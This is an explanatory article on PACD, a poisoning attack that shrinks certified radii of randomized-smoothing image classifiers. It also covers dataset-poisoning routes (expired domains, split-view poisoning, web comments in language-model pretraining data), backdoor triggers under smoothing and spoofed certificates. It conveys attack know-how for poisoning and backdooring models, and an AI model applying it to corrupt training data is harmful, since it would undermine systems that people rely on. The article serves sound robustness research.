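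### Changes for MACER and SmoothAdv

When the victim trains with Gaussian augmentation, the inner loss is the cross-entropy on one noisy copy of each training image. To attack MACER, the attacker uses MACER's loss instead, so the soft radius appears in both the inner and outer problems. The victim's training increases it on the training images, while the attacker tries to reduce it on the held-out ones. To make the search easier, Mehra and colleagues averaged over only two noisy copies per training image when they built the poisons. The victim used 16, as Zhai and colleagues had, so it trained with a stronger version of the defence than the one used to build the poisons.

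SmoothAdv is harder to include because its loss contains a maximization, the search for an adversarial version of each training image. An exact attack would have to solve three nested problems and track how the adversarial images change with the weights and the poisons. PACD approximates this by computing adversarial versions of the clean and poisoned images, treating them as a fixed dataset, and applying Gaussian augmentation to it. It recomputes the adversarial images after every step and makes one training update per round instead of ten.

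To save time, Mehra and colleagues found each adversarial example with two gradient steps and a single noisy copy of the input. Salman and colleagues used between one and eight copies in training. A single copy leaves nothing to average, so the search attacks the base classifier at one noisy point instead of the smoothed classifier. The victim trained with the same settings, so Mehra and colleagues tested a light version of SmoothAdv.

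### What the attacker knows and controls

Akshay Mehra, the paper's lead author, called PACD a "grey box" attack in an interview for TechTalks' *Adversarial machine learning*. The attacker knows the victim's network architecture and training method but not its weights. In the experiments, the attacker also used the same σ as the victim. The algorithm also trains on clean images of the other classes, so the attacker needs those images or similar ones.

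In the main experiments, the attacker alters every training image of the target class. For CIFAR-10, these are about 4,500 images of ships, a tenth of the training set. The attacker cannot change labels, images of other classes, the training program or the test images.

The budget ε is 0.1 for MNIST and 0.03 for CIFAR-10, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1, or about 25 and 8 levels out of 255. Mehra and colleagues chose values similar to those used in earlier work on imperceptible adversarial examples, and describe the poisoned images as visually indistinguishable from clean ones.

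The same changes are large when measured by their total length. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a change of 0.1 in every pixel has an ℓ2 length of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. A CIFAR-10 image has 3072 values, each of which can change by 0.03, so the limit is 0.03 × √3072, or about 1.66. The clean networks in the main experiments had an ACR of 0.90 to 1.55 on the MNIST target class and 0.48 to 0.76 on the CIFAR-10 one. The attacker can thus move a training image about two to three times the average distance certified at test time. These lengths are upper limits, since the poisons need not use the full budget in every pixel.

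They may also help explain why training on noise does not protect the victim. At σ = 0.25, the noise moves a CIFAR-10 image much further in total than the poison budget allows, but its standard deviation in any single direction is only 0.25. If many poisoned images share a shift of length 1.66 in one direction, it is more than six standard deviations of the noise, and the network can still learn from it. Poisons built for standard training presumably depend on patterns that the noise hides.

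### How realistic is this access?

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes one way to get altered images into a training set. Large datasets such as ImageNet are sometimes distributed over many web domains, each hosting one part, and some of these domains expire. Will Pearce pointed out at the Black Hat security conference in 2023 that an attacker could buy an expired domain and control its part of the dataset. The attacker could then serve slightly altered copies of the original images, and anyone who downloaded them would still pair them with the original labels. Checking the files against stored fingerprints would expose the change.

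*LLM Security* (2025) uses the term split-view poisoning for content that changes after the makers of a dataset have indexed it. The survey also covers front-running, which targets datasets that take periodic snapshots of crowdsourced content. An attacker who times an edit to the snapshot needs to control the content only briefly.

The newest measurements concern text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) checked 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, for public comment sections and found them on 3.4%. It concludes that outsiders can feasibly insert poison into the training data of language models. However, only some kinds of poison survived synthetic rewriting of the data, and advertisements were not a workable way to insert poison.

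Some people are already trying to poison training data. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports on a project that asks website owners to hide links to faulty program code where AI companies' crawlers will collect it. He also mentions software that artists use to subtly alter their images to stop AI systems from copying their work. It is unknown how many site owners will join or whether companies can filter the material out.

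A determined attacker could probably get some altered images into a scraped dataset, but controlling every image of a class is much harder. If the pictures of ships come from hundreds of websites or contributors, none of them has the access that the main experiments assume. The assumption is more reasonable when one supplier, labelling contractor or public download provides the whole class. Mehra and colleagues also tried a version of the attack that targets single test images. It alters 500 training images (1% of CIFAR-10) but doubles the budget to 0.06.

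The poisons must also reach the training program intact. In the paper, the victim models trained on the images exactly as the attack produced them, apart from random flips and crops. Scraped photographs are often compressed and resized first, which might weaken a finely tuned pattern, but the paper does not test this.

### The cost, and why there is no ImageNet result

Mehra and colleagues ran the attack on a workstation with two graphics processors (GPUs). On CIFAR-10, each round used 200 training images, 20 of them poisoned, and 20 held-out images. If an epoch is one pass over the 4,500 poisoned images, the 50 epochs they list for the attack come to about 11,000 rounds and 112,000 training updates. That is five times the 22,500 updates in one of their ordinary CIFAR-10 training runs, not counting the work of solving the linear systems.

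They left ImageNet to future work because the optimization would have to run over too many batches. A single training run with Gaussian augmentation took Zhai and colleagues 1.3 hours on one GPU for CIFAR-10 and 54 hours on four GPUs for ImageNet, about 160 times as much GPU time. An attack that keeps restarting the network needs the equivalent of several runs. The lack of an ImageNet result therefore reflects the amount of computation required and isn't evidence that larger datasets resist poisoning. Mehra told TechTalks that it would be interesting to see whether poisons computed on part of a large training set also work on the whole set, which would greatly reduce the computation the attack needs.

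## How far do the radii fall, and does accuracy survive?

On CIFAR-10, PACD reduced the average certified radius (ACR) of the "ship" class by 89%, and most ship images lost their certificates. On MNIST, it halved the ACR of the digit 8, but about 90% of the test images kept a correct, certified label. The networks in both cases were trained with Gaussian augmentation, and they lost more than those trained with the other two methods. An attacker's ability to shrink the radii without hurting accuracy therefore depends heavily on the dataset.

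### The design of the experiments

For each target class, Mehra and colleagues trained five networks on the poisoned data, each starting from different random weights, and compared them with networks trained the same way on clean data. They used Cohen and colleagues' settings to certify each network on 500 randomly chosen test images of that class, which the attacker had not altered. With 500 images, the sampling error in certified accuracy is at most about four points either way.

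Mehra and colleagues also tested whether changes of the same size would shrink the radii as much without bilevel optimization. They watermarked the target-class images by overlaying an image from another class at 10% opacity, then clipped the changes to the same ε as the poisons. Clipping does nothing on MNIST, where the overlay cannot change a pixel by more than 0.1, but on CIFAR-10 it limits every change to 0.03. Networks trained on PACD's poisons had smaller radii than those trained on either clean or watermarked images, so the damage depends on how the attacker chooses the changes as well as on their size.

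### The losses on the target class

The table gives results for Gaussian augmentation. The last column is the mean radius of the images that still have a correct certificate, calculated by dividing the ACR by the certified accuracy at radius 0.

| Target class | Training data | ACR | Certified accuracy at r = 0 | Mean radius of certified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ship, σ = 0.25 | Clean | 0.521 | 85.76% | 0.61 |
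| CIFAR-10 ship, σ = 0.25 | Poisoned | 0.059 | 26.84% | 0.22 |
| MNIST 8, σ = 0.5 | Clean | 1.48 | 99.16% | 1.49 |
| MNIST 8, σ = 0.5 | Poisoned | 0.73 | 90.68% | 0.81 |

These losses are much larger than the "more than 30%" in the abstract of Mehra and colleagues' paper, a figure that describes the attack across all its settings. They are also much larger than the variation between training runs. On MNIST, the standard deviation of the ACR was 0.02 for the clean networks and 0.10 for the poisoned ones. The victim's random starting weights therefore affect how much damage the poisons do, but even favorable starting weights would not have preserved most of the radius.

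Certified radii fell less for networks trained with MACER and SmoothAdv, perhaps partly because the attacks on them were weaker. Mehra and colleagues built the poisons against MACER using a weight of 1 on the radius term in its loss, whereas the victim trained with a weight between 4 and 16 and with more noisy copies per image. The attack on SmoothAdv only approximated SmoothAdv's search for adversarial images. The SmoothAdv networks on CIFAR-10 also trained without the random flips and crops that the other networks used. A better-matched attack might do more damage to both methods, so the results don't establish which of the three training methods resists poisoning best.

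The attack also works on classes other than ships and eights. Mehra and colleagues built a separate set of poisons for each of the ten classes in both datasets, again with Gaussian augmentation, and the ACR of the targeted class fell every time. It fell further when they increased the poison budget ε. An attacker with a larger budget can still choose any poison that a smaller one allows, so the best possible attack is always at least as strong. But larger changes are also easier to see, which limits the attacker.

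### How much of the loss comes from new errors?

The ACR can fall because certified images have smaller radii or because fewer images have correct certificates. The two factors multiply exactly:

ACR = (certified accuracy at radius 0) × (mean radius of the certified images).

On CIFAR-10, the number of certified images and their mean radius both fell by about two thirds. Of the 500 test images of ships, the clean networks certified about 429, with a mean radius of 0.61, and the poisoned ones certified about 134, with a mean radius of 0.22. Either change alone would have severely reduced the ACR, to about 0.16 if only the number of certified images had fallen and to about 0.19 if only their mean radius had.

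On MNIST, nearly all the drop in ACR came from smaller radii. The number of certified eights fell only from about 496 to about 453, which alone would have reduced the ACR from 1.48 to about 1.35. The smaller radii alone would have reduced it to about 0.80.

These mean radii probably understate how much individual images lost, because the images most likely to lose their certificates are those that started with small radii. If the 134 ships that kept a certificate had a mean radius above 0.61 under clean training, they lost more than the table suggests. Comparing each image's radius before and after poisoning would avoid this problem.

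Certified accuracy can also fall when the predicted labels are still correct, because the standard procedure abstains if the correct class gets the most votes but less than half of them. Some of the 295 or so ships that lost their certificates may still get the label "ship" from the smoothed classifier. The CIFAR-10 result shows that the poisoned networks could rarely certify ships correctly, but not how often they mislabeled them.

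Mehra and colleagues acknowledge that certified accuracy falls along with the radius because the two are correlated. PACD clearly reduces accuracy on CIFAR-10, although their abstract contrasts it with attacks that reduce accuracy on a few target points. It hurt accuracy there more than poisons built to make standard networks misclassify ships, which left networks trained with Gaussian augmentation at 88% accuracy. The comparison is loose because that figure is the base classifier's ordinary accuracy, but it suggests that matching the victim's training method mattered more than targeting accuracy.

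### Why the attack does not protect accuracy

PACD minimizes only the ACR, with no term that rewards correct labels. Suppose the poisons have reduced the probability of "ship" for some held-out image to 0.51. Its radius is nearly zero, but Φ⁻¹ has a slope of about 2.5 at one half, so pushing the probability lower still reduces the ACR slightly. Once the image is misclassified, neither making the mistake more confident nor correcting it would reduce the ACR further.

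An attacker who wanted to preserve accuracy could add a penalty for misclassified held-out images to the outer problem. This would favour poisons that bring many images close to the decision boundary without pushing them across it. Some attacks on other forms of robustness are designed to preserve ordinary accuracy, but PACD's experiments do not measure how much of the reduction in radius an attacker would have to give up to do so.

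Accuracy probably fell less on MNIST because its classes are further apart relative to the poison budget. In the linear model, only test points between the old and new boundaries change label. The eights had a mean radius of 1.49 under the clean networks, so most could lose 0.7 and stay on the correct side. The CIFAR-10 ships had a mean radius of only 0.61, while the CIFAR-10 budget was more than half the MNIST budget in total length. The two rows also differ in σ and network architecture, so this explanation is only plausible.

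### What the whole test set would show

A victim who looks only at results for the whole test set would see a much smaller drop, because the target class makes up about a tenth of the images. If the other nine classes were unaffected, the certified accuracy at radius 0 over all ten would fall by about 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.85 points on MNIST, and the ACR would fall by about 0.046 on CIFAR-10 and 0.075 on MNIST.

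Mehra and colleagues report results only for the target class, so the effect on other classes is unknown. In the linear model, the other class gains as much radius as the target class loses. If something similar happens in a network, airplanes and trucks could gain some of the radius that ships lose, and the overall figures would change even less. The poisons could just as well damage features that several classes share.

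A fall of 5.9 points would be obvious to someone who had also trained on clean data. When Sun and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks three times with different random seeds, the standard deviation of certified accuracy at radius 0 was 0.1 to 0.5 points. But a victim who does not suspect poisoning has no clean copy to compare with, and published results are a poor substitute. For Gaussian augmentation at σ = 0.25 on a 110-layer network, Zhai and colleagues report 75% and Sun and colleagues report 81.3%, a difference about as large as the effect of the poisoning.

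Listing the results by class would make the CIFAR-10 attack easy to notice, because it would show the networks certifying only about 27% of ships. On MNIST, the 91% certified accuracy for eights might look like an ordinary weakness, but their ACR would stand out if the other digits had ACRs close to the clean value for eights.

### The case against the average certified radius

These comparisons rely on the ACR, which Sun and colleagues argue researchers should stop using to evaluate randomized smoothing. They examined 13 papers on general smoothing methods published at major conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of these customized the network and claimed the best results to date. Seven of those ten based that claim on the ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

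Part of their case is a theorem that a useless classifier can have an arbitrarily large ACR. Consider a classifier that always returns the most common of K classes. All noisy copies agree, so every image of that class has the largest radius that n samples can certify, σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). The class contains at least 1/K of the images, so

ACR ≥ (σ/K) · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

The right-hand side grows without limit as n increases, but extremely slowly. For ten equally common classes at σ = 0.25, the useless classifier has an ACR of about 0.095 with 100,000 noisy copies per image, and it would need about 10³⁵⁰ copies to reach an ACR of 1. The theorem therefore has little practical effect on an ACR over ten balanced classes.

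The problem is more serious for an ACR over a single class, which is what PACD attacks. A network that labels everything "ship" would have an ACR of about 0.95 on ships, compared with the clean network's 0.521. Some of the fall after poisoning could therefore come from the network predicting "ship" less often on all images, which might even improve the results for other classes. We would need the results for those classes to tell whether this happened.

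Sun and colleagues' more practical objection is that easy images get most of the weight in the ACR, because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1. The radius grows by about 2.5σ per unit of p_A at p_A = 0.5, but by more than 1,000σ per unit near the largest p_A that 100,000 samples can certify. Raising an image's p_A doesn't change the ACR if p_A stays below 0.5.

Sun and colleagues found the same bias in training methods. Compared with Gaussian augmentation, the newer methods make the base classifier more reliable on easy images and less reliable on hard ones. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, for example, SmoothAdv certified 33.7% of images at radius 1.0, compared with 23.7% for Gaussian augmentation. At radius 0, it certified fewer images than Gaussian augmentation, 65.3% compared with 68.7%. They also measured how strongly easy and hard images affect the network's weights during training. With Gaussian augmentation,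 the average gradient from an easy image was 0.45 times as large as from a hard one. With CAT-RS, the method with the best previous ACR, it was 4.28 times as large.

To show how far this bias goes, Sun and colleagues trained a network to neglect hard images. They started with Gaussian augmentation, discarded images with low p_A partway through training, sampled the easiest remaining ones more often, and searched for noise that would still fool the network on them. At σ = 1.0, this procedure discarded 42% of the CIFAR-10 training images. The network nevertheless reached an ACR of 0.844, compared with 0.815 for CAT-RS and 0.534 for Gaussian augmentation. Its certified accuracy at radius 0 was 42.0%, against 51.5% for Gaussian augmentation. They accept that the field has made progress at large radii, where this network also improved, but object that the ACR hides the accompanying loss of accuracy.

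The ACR also depends on the number of noise samples, which can change which of two classifiers scores higher. In Sun and colleagues' two-class example, one classifier always gives the same answer and the other is always right with p_A = 0.9. The constant classifier has the higher ACR with 50 samples per image, the lower with 100 (0.750 against 0.756), and the higher again with 200 (0.913 against 0.909) or any larger number.

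### What this means for the PACD results

The critique mainly concerns comparisons between training methods, where a higher ACR may come from doing worse on hard images. In the PACD experiments, Mehra and colleagues changed only the data and kept the training method, σ and the number of samples fixed, so the fall in the ACR is not an artefact of a changed measurement. The certified accuracies are independent evidence of the damage.

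The size of the fall is harder to interpret, because a large drop in radius can come from a small drop in p_A. At σ = 0.5, a radius of 1.49 corresponds to a p_A of about 99.9%, and a radius of 0.81 to about 95%. A typical certified eight thus lost nearly half its radius because the base classifier now assigned about one noisy copy in twenty to another class, compared with about one in seven hundred before. Someone who needed protection at radius 1.0 has lost it, but the base classifier still recognizes most noisy eights. On CIFAR-10, p_A fell further, from about 99% to 81%, and those figures cover only the ships that kept their certificates.

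The relative loss also depends on the number of noisy copies sampled. If p_A falls from 99.9% to 95% at σ = 0.5, the certified radius with 100,000 copies falls from about 1.50 to 0.81, or by 46%. With 100 copies, if all of them agree before the poisoning and 95 agree after it, the radius falls from 0.75 to 0.51, or by 32%. The relative loss is smaller with 100 copies because a small sample cannot certify very large radii even for a clean network, so the radius starts lower.

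The same drop in average certified radius (ACR) can also come from quite different kinds of damage. Suppose a clean network classifies every image correctly with p_A = 0.99, which gives an ACR of about 0.58 at σ = 0.25. One attack lowers p_A to about 0.88 for every image. Another leaves half the images untouched and makes the network misclassify the rest. Both attacks halve the ACR, but the smoothed classifier's accuracy stays at 100% after the first and falls to 50% after the second.

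Sun and colleagues suggest reporting the distribution of p_A instead, where p_A is the probability that the base classifier returns the correct class on a noisy copy of an image. For each value p between 0 and 1, the distribution gives the share of test images with p_A of at least p. In the example above, the first attack would move the whole distribution from 0.99 to 0.88, while the second would leave half of it at 0.99 and move the rest below 0.5. If one network has a larger share than another at every p from 0.5 to 1, it is better at every radius and for every sampling budget. If each network has the larger share at some values of p in that range, neither is better overall.

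The distribution of p_A requires no extra computation, because the certification procedure already counts how many noisy copies receive each class. Researchers can also use it to predict results with other settings. For example, certifying a radius of 0.5 at σ = 1.0 with 100 samples and α = 0.01 requires a p_A of about 0.81. Sun and colleagues used the distribution for their own network to find that 31.6% of the test images would qualify, without running the network again. They can also convert published curves of certified accuracy against radius into a distribution of p_A, as long as the original procedure used many samples.

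For a poisoned network, the distribution for the target class would separate images with a smaller majority from those with no majority. It would not identify every wrong label, because an image with a p_A below one half may still get the correct label. A distribution over all ten classes would understate the damage to the target class, just as the overall accuracy does.

### Are the poisoned networks easier to attack?

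Mehra and colleagues attacked the smoothed classifiers directly to find out whether the decision boundary had really moved closer to the test images. They used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves an image in the direction that increases the network's loss and pulls it back if it exceeds the permitted distance. They ran it for 100 steps at each of several ℓ2 distances between 0.01 and 10, averaging over 20 noisy copies of each MNIST image and 10 of each CIFAR-10 image. For each test image, they recorded the smallest distance at which the attack succeeded.

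The average distance from an input to the adversarial example found by the attack was smaller for the poisoned networks. The boundary can be no further away than that example, so this distance is an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, while the certified radius is a lower bound. Poisoning reduced both, which is good evidence that the boundary moved closer, but not proof, because the true distance could have stayed the same while both bounds fell.

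New errors may also lower the average. A misclassified image needs no perturbation to fool the network, so an attack on it would presumably succeed at the smallest distance tried. This could account for much of the fall on CIFAR-10, where most ships lost their certificates. The MNIST result is more informative because most of the eights were still classified correctly.

### Other training methods, larger networks and fewer poisons

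Mehra and colleagues also tested their poisons on networks trained with a different method from the one the attacker assumed. Poisons built against Gaussian augmentation still reduced the radii of networks trained with MACER or SmoothAdv. All three methods train on noisy images, so the attacker may only need to know that the victim will use smoothing.

They also trained two larger networks, ResNet-56 and ResNet-110, on poisons built for ResNet-20, with three training runs for each. The target was again the ship class, now with σ = 0.5, and its radii fell for both networks. Mehra told TechTalks that poisons made for moderately deep networks transfer well to much deeper ones, which matters because building the poisons takes the most computation. However, all these networks have the same basic design, so the experiment doesn't show whether the poisons would work on a different kind of network,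 such as a vision transformer.

To test the version of the attack that targets single images, Mehra and colleagues randomly chose five test images of birds. For each one, they altered the 500 training images of birds closest to it, doubling ε to 0.06. Across the five targets and three networks trained with Gaussian augmentation, the mean radius fell from 0.63 to 0.26, a loss of 59%.

By the rule for the linear model, altering a ninth of a class with twice the budget should do only about two ninths as much damage as altering the whole class with the original budget. The damage to the network was greater, probably because the attacker could choose training images close to the target and bend the boundary only near it. But the result is a mean over five images, and one target could have lost its certificate entirely while another lost very little. Mehra and colleagues do not state the σ for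 this experiment. If it was 0.25, the mean radii correspond to a fall in p_A from about 99% to 85%, and if it was 0.5, from about 90% to 70%.

### Has anyone repeated the experiments?

A brief search in October 2026 found no independent replication of PACD and no later attack that repeats its experiments on newer systems. Among the closest matches, *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) lists a bilevel poisoning attack from 2021, apparently PACD, as related work, but it studies the theory of how smoothed classifiers generalize. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) develops guarantees against poisoned training data.

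The measured losses come from one research group and two datasets of small images, with networks trained from scratch. PACD predates the systems that place a pretrained diffusion model in front of the classifier. An attacker would have to poison the training data for the denoiser, the classifier or both, and the victim may not train either one if the system is built from off-the-shelf parts. Repeating the CIFAR-10 experiment on such a system, with results for all ten classes, would show whether the 89% loss is typical or specific to a small network trained with Gaussian augmentation.

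## Why does a certificate computed on a poisoned model still look valid?

It looks valid because it is valid. A certificate describes one trained network and one input, and it holds for that network whether the training data were clean or poisoned. The guarantee that Cohen and colleagues proved for their certification procedure is, in full:

For any fixed base classifier f, noise level σ and input x, the certification procedure either abstains or returns a class c and a radius r such that the smoothed classifier g satisfies g(x + δ) = c for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ < r. This guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − α over the noise draws.

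The word "every" applies to changes to the input. The network f stays fixed throughout, and nothing in the guarantee ranges over training sets.

The proof doesn't depend on training either. Each step needs very little from f:

| Step | What it requires of f |
|---|---|
| Start from the class probabilities at x | f returns class c for at least a share p_A of the noisy copies, and any other class for at most p_B |
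| Bound the share that c keeps, and the share another class can gain, when the noise cloud shifts by δ | Only those two probabilities. The rest of the argument compares two Gaussian densities |
| Find the shifts for which c still has the larger share | Nothing more. This step is algebra and gives the radius |
| Estimate p_A from a count of noisy copies | Each copy is an independent trial with the same probability of returning c |

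Cohen and colleagues note that the theorem holds for any deterministic or random function f from images to classes, however f was trained. In the earlier example, where poisoning lowers p_A from 0.99 to 0.76, the radius of 0.58 is correct for the clean network and the radius of 0.18 is correct for the poisoned one.

The error probability α doesn't change either, because the procedure draws its noise after training, and an attacker who alters only training images cannot influence those draws. At α = 0.001, on average at most 0.5 of every 500 certificates should have too large a radius, whether the network is clean or poisoned.

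### What the guarantee leaves out

The certification procedure receives only a network, an image and a noise level. Without the correct label, it may certify a class c that is wrong. It also cannot establish that the training data were clean, and because it doesn't train a second network, it cannot show what radius clean data would have given.

The guarantee also covers only the ideal smoothed classifier g, while a working system estimates g's prediction from a limited number of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure abstains unless the leading class is clearly ahead of the runner-up. With 100 copies, two classes and α = 0.001, at least 67 copies must agree. An attacker can therefore try to force an abstention with a change smaller than the certified radius. For the image with p_A = 0.76, a change of length 0.11 could in the worst case lower the share to 0.60, and the procedure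 would then abstain about nine times in ten. With p_A = 0.99, lowering the share to 0.60 would take a change of about 0.52. Poisoning can thus make abstentions easier to force, although every certificate remains true.

### A true radius that poisoning has reduced

In the attack by Mehra and colleagues, the certificates on test images are true, but the radii are smaller than clean training would have produced. The loss of robustness seems real, since direct attacks on the poisoned networks also succeeded with smaller perturbations. But a user who has only the poisoned network will find it hard to tell that an attacker caused the small radii, because small radii have many ordinary causes.

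A model's average certified radius (ACR) depends on the training method as well as on whether the data was poisoned. The ResNet-20 that Mehra and colleagues trained on clean CIFAR-10 data without noise had an ACR close to zero on ships. ACR also depends on the smoothing noise level σ and on the class, because some classes are harder to recognize under noise than others. The following results for the target classes show how a poisoned network can match or exceed the ACR of a clean one.

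| Target class | Training method | σ | Data | ACR | Certified accuracy at r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ship | MACER | 0.5 | Poisoned | 0.521 | 65.2% |
| CIFAR-10 ship | SmoothAdv | 0.5 | Clean | 0.479 | 65.8% |
| MNIST 8 | SmoothAdv | 0.5 | Poisoned | 1.037 | 93.8% |
| MNIST 8 | SmoothAdv | 0.25 | Clean | 0.896 | 99.2% |

On the ships, the poisoned MACER networks have almost the same certified accuracy as the clean SmoothAdv networks and a slightly higher ACR. A user who compared them with published SmoothAdv results would find nothing wrong. On the eights, the larger σ more than makes up for the radius lost to poisoning, though certified accuracy is about five percentage points lower.

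Poor image quality can also reduce the radii. For MACER at σ = 0.25, the ACR on ships was 0.593 with clean images, 0.486 with watermarked ones and 0.379 with poisoned ones. Nobody had optimized the watermarks to do damage, yet they lowered the ACR half as much as the poisons did. The ACR also varies by chance from one network to another. At σ = 0.5, MACER's ACR on ships averaged 0.759 on clean data and 0.521 on poisoned data, with a standard deviation of 0.11 in both cases, so a single network with an ACR of 0.64 could plausibly have come from either.

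Per-class results would expose the strongest attack on the ship class. To detect the milder attacks, the user would need to compare the model with a second network trained the same way on data known to be clean. A user with enough clean data to train that network would have little reason to use the suspect data.

A user can still act safely on a reduced radius. Suppose a system accepts only predictions with a certified radius of at least 0.5. It would accept the image whose radius was 0.58 under clean training, but reject the same image after poisoning reduces the radius to 0.18. The attack makes the system less useful because it rejects more images, but it doesn't make the system accept a prediction with less protection than the rule requires.

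### A true certificate around a wrong label

A certificate can also apply to a wrong label. If the model classifies most noisy copies of a dog picture as "ship", the procedure will certify "ship", and the certificate will correctly guarantee that small changes to the picture won't change that label.

Poisoning can produce this result through a trigger, a pattern planted during training that makes the network return the attacker's chosen class whenever it appears in an image. Sun and Kolter (2023), in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, measured whether triggers still work after smoothing, because they wanted to recover hidden triggers by following the gradients of the smoothed network. They averaged the network's output probabilities over noisy copies of an image, usually 40, and in one version a diffusion model first removed noise from each copy.

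The table gives their results with the denoiser for two ImageNet classifiers, one with a nine-pixel trigger and the other with a single-pixel trigger, both in the top left of the image. Trigger success is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the attacker's class. The σ = 0 row is for the original network without smoothing.

| σ | Nine pixels: clean accuracy | Nine pixels: trigger success | One pixel: clean accuracy | One pixel: trigger success |
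|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 99.3% | 68.1% | 79.7% |
| 0.12 | 66.1% | 99.4% | 65.6% | 59.2% |
| 0.25 | 63.1% | 87.7% | 62.3% | 21.5% |
| 0.50 | 57.7% | 1.7% | 56.7% | 4.0% |
| 1.00 | 47.1% | 0.1% | 47.8% | 0.0% |

At σ = 0.25, a common setting for certification, the nine-pixel trigger still worked on most images. At σ = 0.5 it almost never did, and clean accuracy was about five points lower. Larger triggers kept working at higher noise levels. A 30-by-30-pixel square, planted in a two-class network, succeeded on 54% of images without smoothing and on 48% to 64% at the four noise levels. A polygon trigger succeeded on all images up to σ = 0.25 and on 40% at σ = 1.0, but that test used only five images.

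Without the denoiser, the success rates are harder to interpret because the network also misclassified almost all clean images. At σ = 0.25, the nine-pixel trigger worked on 94.9% of images, but clean accuracy had fallen to 2.8%. At σ = 1.0, the single-pixel trigger worked on 97.0% of images and clean accuracy was 0.1%, probably because the network assigned almost every image to the attacker's class, with or without the trigger.

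Sun and Kolter measured success rates and did not compute certified radii, so the number of triggered images that would have received a certificate is unknown. It is probably large where the trigger nearly always works, but an average of output probabilities can favour a class that the network predicts for fewer than half of the noisy copies. Most of their backdoors were not designed to defeat smoothing. When they tried to defeat it with a trigger made of Gaussian noise, the denoiser removed the trigger's effect completely at σ = 0.12, but the trigger remained highly effective when they smoothed the network without a denoiser.

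Certificates on clean images do protect against some triggers, even in a poisoned network, because adding a trigger is a change to the test input. If a clean image has certified radius r and its triggered copy has a different label with radius r′, the two images must be at least r + r′ apart. Otherwise some image would lie within both radii and need two labels. A clean image is therefore provably safe from any trigger that moves it by less than its radius. The single-pixel trigger moves an image by 1.04 on average. A radius that large is possible at σ = 0.5 but not at σ = 0.25, where 100,000 samples can certify at most 0.95. The nine-pixel trigger moves an image by 3.08 on average. Of the noise levels tested, only σ = 1.0 allows a radius that large, and this trigger hardly ever worked there anyway. The two larger triggers move an image by 25.09 and 47.51 on average, far beyond any radius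 that 100,000 samples can certify at these noise levels.

An attacker can get a certificate for a wrong label without poisoning anything, by altering the image before the system certifies it. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, call this a "spoofed" certificate. Their Shadow Attack searches for a change that makes the model misclassify noisy copies of the image. It penalizes changes that are uneven across the image, shift its average colour, or affect the red, green and blue values differently, but it doesn't limit the change's total length. The altered image looks natural, a little lighter or darker in places, but can be much further from the original than any certified radius.

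The less restricted version of the attack succeeded on every tested image where the smoothed classifier didn't abstain. The table compares the mean certified radii.

| Dataset | σ | Natural images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
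| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the altered images have larger radii on average than the natural ones, but in their results the altered ImageNet images have smaller average radii at the two higher noise levels. This may be because they tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes to save computation, and so may have missed the class with the largest radius. They also attacked a SmoothAdv network on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, where the altered images had a mean radius of 0.65, compared with 0.60 for the natural ones. A large radius is therefore no evidence that an image is unaltered or that its label is correct.

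### An average measured on other images

Each certificate covers one image, while the average certified radius (ACR) is computed over a sample of images. The ACR can be accurate for that sample but wrong for images the system receives later, for example if a new camera produces blurrier pictures. The certificates for the earlier images would still hold.

This gap matters because many users will probably certify only before deployment. Certification is slow, whereas predicting the class of an ImageNet image from 100 noisy copies took Cohen and colleagues only 0.15 seconds. Prediction gives no radius, so users who rely on it have to assume that new images are about as robust as those in the original sample. It abstains more often when the top two classes are close, but some abstentions are normal. With 100 copies at σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of ordinary ImageNet images.

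Poisoning could make the test sample misleading. Mehra and colleagues certified clean test images, but a victim who sets aside part of a scraped dataset for testing may certify poisoned ones. In the linear model, a clean point of the target class loses ε/2 of radius, but a poisoned one gains ε/2 because it moves twice as far as the boundary. In the earlier worked example, the two negative training points had a mean radius of 0.4 before the attack and 0.5 after it. Clean points at the original positions would now have a mean radius of 0.3. If deep networks behave similarly, a poisoned network tested on poisoned images could appear more robust than one trained on clean data.

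### Does a certificate provide security?

*Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu et al., 2024) pointed out that certificates cannot distinguish clean images from attacked ones, because both can be certified. *Position* (Cullen, Montague et al., 2025) developed this into a broader criticism of the field, arguing that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. Researchers usually describe the certified radius as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. That description assumes the current label is correct, which a researcher can check on a test set but a user of a deployed system usually cannot. Without this assumption, the radius is only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest image with a different label. If the image has already been attacked, that nearest image could have the correct label.

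Cullen and colleagues' central theorem is that a certificate of a given size may belong to a correct or an incorrect prediction, so its existence does not show whether the input was attacked. Their example is a classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75 for every input. At σ = 0.25, each image would get a radius of about 0.17, but the certificates would be useless. They warn that such guarantees may be "security theater" if users take them as a reason to skip other precautions. They also argue that only people with trusted access to a model should see its certificates, because an attacker can use the radii to avoid searching where no adversarial example exists.

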